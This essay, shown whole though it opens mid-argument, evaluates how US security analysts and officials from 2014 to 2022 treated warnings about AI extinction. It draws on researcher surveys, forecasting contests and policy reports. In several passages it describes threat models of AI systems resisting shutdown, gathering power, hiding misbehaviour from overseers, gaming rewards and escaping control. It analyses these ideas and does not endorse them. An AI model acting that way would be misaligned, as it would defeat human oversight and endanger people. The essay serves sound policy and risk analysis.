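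These shifts suggest that many researchers were making up a number on the spot. An analyst could not have defended 5 per cent over 2 or 10. But the median stayed above zero under every wording, so an analyst also could not have claimed that researchers in general considered the danger imaginary.

### What officials could have learned

JASON's advisers could not have used the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, because researchers were still filling it in while the advisers were hearing their speakers. Its results did not fit well with JASON's statement that most computer scientists thought the existential warnings "at best uninformed". Respondents were shown Stuart Russell's argument that a capable machine with slightly wrong goals would protect itself and gather resources, and 70 per cent thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. However, most were deferring the problem,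 as 63 per cent thought working on it was less valuable than working on the field's other problems, and only 8 per cent thought it more valuable.

By 2022 the share who thought the problem at least moderately important had risen to 82 per cent, and the share who thought work on it less valuable had fallen to 40 per cent. The share who wanted AI safety research given higher priority had risen from 49 to 69 per cent.

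The White House did cite a survey in 2016. In a passage that MIRI reproduced, the council reported that half the respondents thought human-level AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040, the same date as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. This is only just compatible with the council's own estimate of "at least decades", since 2040 was 24 years away and half the respondents expected an even chance by then.

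The Congressional Research Service had less excuse in April 2018, when it told Congress that experts generally agreed general AI was many decades away. A forecast of 45 years fits that description, but the same forecast gave a 10 per cent chance within nine years. The experts also disagreed, with a median of 28 years among researchers with first degrees from China and 76 among those with first degrees from the United States. That gap would surely have interested Congress, which was hearing a great deal about the race with China at the time.

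### One chance in 200

An analyst in 2017 could have combined these estimates into one number. The average forecast was a 10 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2025, and the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that such machines would turn out extremely badly. Multiplying the two gives a 0.5 per cent chance, or one in 200, that the machines would arrive by 2025 and eventually cause something like extinction.

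This figure is rough. It combines two kinds of average, because the 10 per cent comes from averaging everyone's forecasts and the 5 per cent is a median. Using the mean of 9 per cent for the bad outcome nearly doubles the result, while using the wording about occupations delays the 10 per cent chance until 2036.

Multiplying averages also ignores whether the same people gave both high answers. In a group of ten researchers, one might be sure that the machines will arrive by 2025 and put the chance of disaster at 50 per cent if they do, while the other nine are sure that they won't arrive by then and put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent if they ever do. The average chance of arrival would be 10 per cent and the median chance of disaster 5 per cent, as in the survey, and their product would be 0.5 per cent. But the average chance of both would be 5 per cent, ten times as high. If the one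 researcher thought the machines perfectly safe, the average chance of both would be zero.

Finally, the question about outcomes covered machines arriving at any time. Machines that arrived early would leave less time for safety research, so a researcher who answered 5 per cent in general might have given a higher figure for machines arriving by 2025.

The forecast gave a 90 per cent chance that no machine would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2025. None could, so the outcome does not show that the forecast was wrong.

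### How forecasts fared

Expert surveys about the distant future are more convincing if experts predict the near future accurately, and in this period they tended to underestimate how fast AI would progress. The National Science and Technology Council noted in 2016 that progress on a well-known image recognition test had surprised experts. The best program's error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, below the human rate of about 5 per cent. AlphaGo beat a Go champion in March 2016, more than a decade earlier than most experts had expected.

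One could reasonably reply that AlphaGo learned Go far less efficiently than a person. It had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when a program would beat the best players after only as many games as a person plays, and the median answer was nearly 18 years. Researchers who had just been badly wrong about Go still thought that learning as efficiently as a person was a long way off.

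The clearest test was a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started in August 2021. In it, 60 to 70 forecasters competed for prize money by predicting AI's best scores on four benchmarks. These are their combined predictions for 30 June 2022 and the actual scores.

| Test | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
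| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on the mathematics problems had been 6.9 per cent when the contest began. Both the mathematics and the exam results fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent confidence ranges. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) recalled that he and other experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. He had paid a separate group with a good record to forecast the mathematics score for 2026, and it had given only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be as high as the one AI reached in 2022.

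Luck played some part, since the record mathematics result appeared on the day of the deadline. School mathematics also falls far short of the abilities an AI would need to take over the world. But the contest weakened any argument that relied on AI progressing slowly and predictably. AI did worse than forecast only on the test of resistance to deception, which matters a great deal to armed forces.

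People could score other forecasts only after 2022. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked the dates that researchers had given for 32 achievements. By his count, the 2016 group was too early on six and too late on six. The 2022 group did much worse, with nine achievements coming sooner than it expected and none later. Some had already happened when it made its forecasts. It predicted that AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2027, though a program had beaten a former champion in 2019.

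Alexander's grades for the 2016 survey depend on how one calculates the researchers' predicted dates. By his calculation, they expected good high-school essays in 2023, which was exactly right, but Grace and colleagues' combined date was 2026. His explanation for the later failure is still persuasive. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, which suggests that people partly choose a number of years that sounds sensible, whatever year it is. If an official heard "decades" in both 2016 and 2021, the same habit may have been the reason.

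### The White House's three milestones

The council's 2016 list was more useful for officials to check than a date, and by the end of 2022 they could have compared it with two well-known systems.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it announced in May 2020, to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. If a user typed in a few examples of a task, GPT-3 could often do the task without further training. It translated, answered trivia questions, added two-digit numbers and wrote short news stories that readers could hardly distinguish from a person's. It was also unreliable. It got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right and struggled with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge.

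DeepMind's Gato, from May 2022, was a single network that did 604 tasks. It played Atari games, described pictures, held conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. On about 450 tasks it reached at least half of an expert's score. DeepMind had trained it on recordings of other systems and people doing those tasks, so it mostly imitated them. What it had learned helped it with some new tasks but not with others.

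| Milestone | Nearest evidence by the end of 2022 | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| One system does a wide range of loosely defined tasks | GPT-3 for tasks involving text; Gato for games and simple robot work | Partly, but no robot could clean a house |
| One method replaces several | The transformer, the network design behind both systems | Largely |
| Learning from one task carries over to others | GPT-3 did tasks for which nobody had specially trained it | Partly |

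An official could have defended either conclusion from this table. The council's example of the first milestone was a housecleaning robot, and no robot on sale could clean nearly as well as a person. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had given machines an even chance of being able to fold laundry by about the start of 2022, but machines still could not do it when Alexander wrote in 2023. Someone who watched only for the housecleaning robot would have seen no sign of general AI.

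GPT-3 was beginning to write software and compose persuasive text, abilities that matter far more to the extinction claim than physical tasks such as folding shirts. By 2022 the evidence favoured the view that progress in narrow AI might lead to general AI, a possibility JASON had left open in 2017.

Ten months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the National Security Commission on AI published an estimate, without citing a source, that breakthroughs in general AI were "decades away".

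### The case for doubt

None of this made the extinction claim probable. Security analysts who doubted it had four kinds of evidence on their side.

AI research had a history of disappointments. The British government withdrew much of its support for the field after a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, and the market for expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists, collapsed in the late 1980s. People in the field call these periods "AI winters". In 2016 nobody could be sure that deep learning would not end the same way. By 2022 it had lasted a decade without a winter, so this reason for doubt had weakened.

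Other predictions besides Simon's about chess had also failed. The council pointed out that early hopes for automatic translation had been "wildly optimistic". Worry about machines taking over was also decades old. The British AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll in 1973, later rediscovered by Müller and Bostrom, that included a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", and most of the rest called it "substantial". A sceptic could fairly say that some experts had been worried for forty years about something that showed no sign of happening.

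The experts also disagreed widely. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41 per cent of those who voted said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann (2017) reported on a San Francisco workshop whose participants gave dates from zero to 80 years away. Some said zero because they counted human civilisation as a superintelligence. Many of the participants worked on AI risk, and even they doubted that anyone could make an informative estimate. They observed that researchers used to think general AI combined the difficulties of quantum gravity, which needs a missing insight, and of building a living cell from scratch, which is enormously complicated. More researchers had recently begun to compare it with quantum computers, which engineers might achieve by steadily improving what they have.

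Disagreement like this is a good reason to reject any confident forecast, whether from people who were sure that superintelligent machines were coming soon or from officials who were sure that they were not.

The strongest reason for doubt was that nobody had demonstrated the mechanism Bostrom described. His argument depends on machines pursuing goals their makers did not intend, then protecting themselves and gathering power to achieve those goals. Engineers had many examples of the first step, such as the boat that circled for points, but by 2022 they had no example of a system taking the second on its own initiative in the real world. GPT-3 did not try to avoid being switched off and had no obvious aim beyond continuing a text. The 2016 respondents were also sceptical of a sudden takeoff, and half thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be correct.

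Bostrom answered that weak systems would not show such behaviour and strong ones would hide it. That may be true, but analysts would have had to accept the most important step on reasoning alone. They could fairly assign that step a low probability, but assigning it zero would have required knowing that the reasoning was wrong, and most of the people who built AI did not claim to know that.

### Forecasts for the years after 2022

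Forecasters also disagreed about what would happen after 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored a tournament the institute had held that year. The tournament's 169 participants were experts on threats such as AI and nuclear war, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. Asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that general AI exists, the experts put the chance at 9 per cent and the superforecasters at 1 per cent.

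Both groups underestimated AI progress on the questions with known answers, the superforecasters more so than the experts. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. But across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the existing trend.

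Forecasts of general AI also depend on what counts as general. As Alexander explains, Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two popular questions about it. The easier one requires abilities such as passing a college entrance exam and playing video games. The harder one requires expert-level answers on any subject and the ability to assemble a Lego set. Both set a lower bar than the surveys of 2016 and 2022, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. An earlier date on Metaculus therefore does not necessarily mean that its forecasters are more optimistic about progress.

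Some later forecasts were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for several tests that year were close to the results, though forecasters underestimated the result on a test of hacking skill by 20 points.

Skill at short-term questions does not help much in judging the extinction claim. In the 2022 tournament, the people who did best on those questions were no more or less worried about human extinction than the people who did worst.

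## Judged by the standards applied to other threats

Three questions about the analysts who set the extinction claim aside need separate answers: whether it was reasonable to think the claim very unlikely, whether it was reasonable to do almost nothing about it, and whether events have proved them right. A doctor may correctly judge that a patient's bad headache is almost certainly harmless and still be wrong to send him home without a cheap test for a bleed in the brain. His recovery would not show that skipping the test was sensible.

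The analysts' belief that the danger was improbable is the easiest of the three to defend. Nobody had shown a machine gathering power or resisting shutdown on its own initiative in the real world, and most AI researchers ranked the problem below others in their field. But how much effort a danger deserves depends on more than its probability. Security analysts should know this better than most people, because much of their profession prepares for events that will probably never happen.

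### Judging with hindsight

Humanity's survival so far is very weak evidence about whether the warnings were right. Someone who in 2016 put the chance of extinction by 2026 at one in 200 thought survival 99.5 per cent likely, and someone who called the idea nonsense thought it certain, so both expected humanity to survive. Bostrom was also thinking of the middle of the century, which is still a long way off.

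AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected, which can mislead readers in the other direction, into concluding that the analysts should have seen it coming. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011), a CNAS report on defence planning, warned against this kind of reasoning. People celebrate Winston Churchill for foreseeing the German threat before the Second World War, but forget his disastrous expectations of the Gallipoli campaign and the many other people whose confident predictions failed.

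Correct predictions and foolish dismissals both become famous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), for example, cites Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine". To learn how often experts are wrong to dismiss an idea, one would also have to count their correct dismissals, which hardly anyone remembers.

### Planning for predictions that fail

In a 2011 report, Danzig offered a standard from inside the security field. The law required the Pentagon to produce a 20-year forecast every four years, and he argued that such forecasts "will probably prove wrong", however credible they look. American planners in 1990 did not foresee the break-up of the Soviet Union or the rapid rise of China. Danzig also cited Philip Tetlock's 15-year study, in which 284 experts answered more than 27,000 questions about politics and economics and did little better than simple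 rules or random guesses.

Danzig thought that predicting when something will happen is harder than predicting what will happen. Europeans had discussed a great war for decades before 1914, yet bond prices did not fall significantly in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. By this standard, advisers who said general AI was "decades away" were making one of the least reliable kinds of prediction. This is a problem for officials who relied on that timeline, as well as for anyone who claims to know when superintelligence will arrive.

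Danzig wanted the Pentagon to "prepare to be unprepared", and he advised officials to delay some decisions until they knew more, as private companies do. By that standard, putting off detailed rules for general AI was good practice.

But Danzig recommended faster action as well as delay. From 2005 to 2008, roadside bombs caused 50 to 80 per cent of American deaths in Iraq, and the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for vehicles that could withstand them. He proposed a second, faster purchasing system that the secretary of defense could use in an emergency. Officials who defer action on general AI likewise need a way to act quickly once the reason for waiting is gone. They could have used the White House's milestones to judge when to act, but there was no agreed response to reaching them.

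Danzig also suggested a way to watch for threats whose form nobody can predict. Detectors for biological attacks looked for a short list of known germs, but attackers could alter those germs or make new ones. He proposed testing the blood of police officers and firefighters as they came off shift, which could reveal a widespread infection whatever the germ. The equivalent for AI would be to look for systems that evade correction or gain access nobody gave them, whatever their design. This would not require forecasting when general AI will arrive, though a very capable machine might hide what it was doing in a way that an infection cannot.

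Danzig's advice applies less well to extinction risk, because he was writing about tanks and vaccines. He expected the Pentagon to be surprised and then adapt, but nobody could adapt after human extinction. Protecting against an irreversible disaster depends more on prevention, which requires some of the foresight that Danzig distrusted.

### Grave threats that had not happened

From the 1960s the Pentagon measured most of its investments against a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, which never came. Few people would call it foolish to have prepared for the invasion, though Danzig thought this approach gave planners too little reason to consider other possibilities. Officials also worked on disasters without precedent. After the Soviet Union broke up, Congress paid to help secure its nuclear weapons and materials, partly to keep them from terrorists, although no terrorist had ever exploded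 a nuclear bomb. By 2011 a DARPA programme had shown that it could make a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks.

| Threat | What people knew about how it could happen | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet invasion of Western Europe | The size and position of the armies | Station troops and buy tanks |
| Accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion | How the weapons work, and how earlier mishaps occurred | Fit locks, improve designs and train crews |
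| Nuclear terrorism | How a bomb works, but not who might steal one | Guard weapons and materials |
| Pandemic from an engineered germ | How diseases spread, but not which germ to expect | Develop adaptable vaccines and broad monitoring |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | A chain of arguments, with only the first step demonstrated | Fund safety research and watch for milestones |

For other threats, the security field usually had a mechanism that experts understood and a measure that some agency could carry out, though it did not demand proof that a disaster would happen. Superintelligence compares badly on both. An analyst who gave it less attention than nuclear terrorism was applying the field's standards correctly.

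The closest precedent for a speculative danger to everyone is the fear among Manhattan Project scientists in 1945 that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton answered three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, and the test went ahead. The scientists were right to check, though the fear turned out to be baseless.

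An analyst could have drawn a rough estimate of one in 200 from the 2016 survey, which is more than 1,600 times Compton's limit. The comparison is partly unfair because physicists could calculate whether the air would burn, while AI researchers were guessing. But even if their guesses were a hundred times too high, the risk would still have been more than 16 times Compton's limit.

### The case for the analysts

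Few defence analysts could judge for themselves whether neural networks might become generally intelligent. They had to rely on AI researchers, most of whom thought other problems in their field deserved more work. The analysts' clients wanted help with the next budget or the next weapon, and an analyst who kept raising a subject they hadn't asked about could lose her influence over decisions she understood well.

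Officials also need a way to limit the attention they give to speculative warnings. If high stakes alone justified funding, anyone could claim an unlimited budget by predicting the end of the world. Asking for a demonstrated mechanism is a good way to sort these warnings, and the extinction claim had no such mechanism.

There was also no obvious policy to recommend. Even in 2025, contributors to Perry World House's collection on general AI broadly agreed that traditional arms control suits it badly. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explained that military and civilian AI are so closely connected that checking compliance with a treaty would expose states' military and economic secrets. They proposed that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. If specialists were still looking for a workable agreement in 2025,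 it is hard to blame a generalist for not having one in 2016.

### The case against them

If the estimate of one in 200 is right, the expected number of American deaths is about 1.6 million, or half a per cent of the population. The stakes were enormous even for an analyst who cared only about Americans alive at the time. Some work would be justified even if the estimate were far too high.

The extinction claim was also much better supported than most predictions of the end of the world. Bostrom had described a mechanism in detail, leading AI scientists had published a research agenda, and the median researcher in the 2016 survey gave an extremely bad outcome a 5 per cent chance. A sensible screening process would have rejected most such predictions but selected this one for closer study.

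A closer look would have taken few resources and would not have required anyone to believe that extinction was likely. A think tank could have held a workshop like RAND's, the White House could have kept its milestones up to date, and an intelligence agency could have assigned someone to follow safety research.

The lack of an obvious policy was a reason to study the subject, since think tanks exist to find policies. Herman Kahn became famous during the Cold War for "thinking about the unthinkable", meaning nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues took him as their model in 2025, and security analysts could have done the same ten years earlier.

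These two cases conflict less than they seem. The first justifies doubting the claim and giving it a small share of the field's attention, and the second shows that this share should have been larger than almost nothing. The duty to study a threat also falls mainly on the field rather than on each analyst. Most defence analysts never write about smallpox, which is fine because others do. An analyst who didn't write about superintelligence in 2016 had the same excuse only if others in her field were studying it, and very few were.

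### How each way of setting the claim aside fares

Even an analyst who thought AI extinction risk plausible could reasonably leave it out of a report on aircraft repairs, but the omission was much less reasonable in a study that looked decades ahead, such as Daniels and Chang's.

Dismissing AI extinction risk as science fiction meets none of the standards applied to other threats. An official who refused to discuss nuclear terrorism because it appears in many thrillers would get little sympathy.

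Existing AI was narrow, but that was a poor reason to stop watching for general AI, because Danzig's argument for preparing is strongest when nobody can predict what comes next.

The White House's decision in 2016 to defer the question of superintelligence was reasonable because it came with milestones. The Congressional Research Service in 2018 and the National Security Commission on AI in 2021 also deferred the question, but without milestones. The commission's deferral was harder to justify than the Research Service's because it came after GPT-3.

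The argument that superintelligence was a distraction is about where to put effort, which is the right question. Geist's version was reasonable disagreement, even if he turns out to be wrong. Writers who ranked superintelligence below other threats without giving reasons deserve less credit.

Treating AI as a race between countries is the hardest approach to defend as a use of effort. Unlike analysts who thought AI would amount to little, those who expected it to decide which country would lead the world could not consistently ignore the chance of losing control of it.

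### What people did after 2022

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which has advised Congress since 2000, released its annual report on 19 November 2024. The first proposal in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" general AI, defined as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. The commissioners wanted Congress to fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the secretary of defense to give the project the Pentagon's top priority for supplies.

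None of the commission's 32 recommendations dealt with losing control of general AI. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) presented the whole subject as a contest, in which whichever country led in key technologies would tip the balance of power in its favour. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* questioned commissioner Jacob Helberg's claim to Reuters that China was racing to build general AI. The first recommendation in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) was a new agency to enforce sanctions and export controls. Another recommendation, on advanced technology competition with China, is classified, so the public cannot tell whether it concerns general AI.

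The proposal came from different people than the analysts of 2014 to 2022, so it is weak evidence of what those analysts thought. But it shows that officials can accept that general AI is coming and still ignore the extinction claim, if they see AI as a race. It also helps the analysts' defence, because if more of them had warned Washington about superintelligence in 2016, some officials might have responded by trying to build it first.

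Schmidt's later work is more relevant to the earlier period, because he chaired the commission that gave general AI a few sentences in 2021. In 2025 he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They listed loss of control of AI alongside rival states and terrorists as a threat to national security. They called it the "least understood" of the three but thought it could do permanent damage.

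Hendrycks and colleagues worried most about AI that does AI research without people. If one such system worked at 100 times human speed and a company ran 10,000 copies of it, even a tenfold overall gain would fit a decade of progress into a year. They thought that people who began this at full speed would probably lose control, and feared that officials afraid of a rival might accept that risk even if it were more than 10 per cent. They therefore opposed the crash programme. They also argued that satellites could easily spot its site, and that China would not wait for an American monopoly or an American accident. They expected states to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, and thought this threat, if managed carefully, could deter everyone from a reckless attempt.

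Schmidt's change of emphasis does not prove that he was wrong in 2021, because AI had since improved enormously. But much of the argument was old. Hendrycks and colleagues quoted Turing's warning from 1951, Good's account of self-improving machines and Danzig's remark that superiority is not the same as security, all of which Schmidt's commission could have used. The commission did not have the more capable AI of 2025 or the public alarm of scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, but it needed neither to recommend milestones or a workshop.

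In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argued that even a state with general AI could not safely attack a nuclear power. It could not test a disarming strike in advance, and its opponent could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks. He therefore thought people might be overstating the worst effects of general AI. He worried more that it would help small groups build weapons of mass destruction or undermine societies.

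Fearon gives reasons that others can check, which the Terminator jokes did not. But his argument is about what one state could do to another. A machine that had escaped everyone's control might not need to disarm a nuclear power. In the scenario that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, it uses biological weapons, which are among the dangers Fearon takes most seriously.
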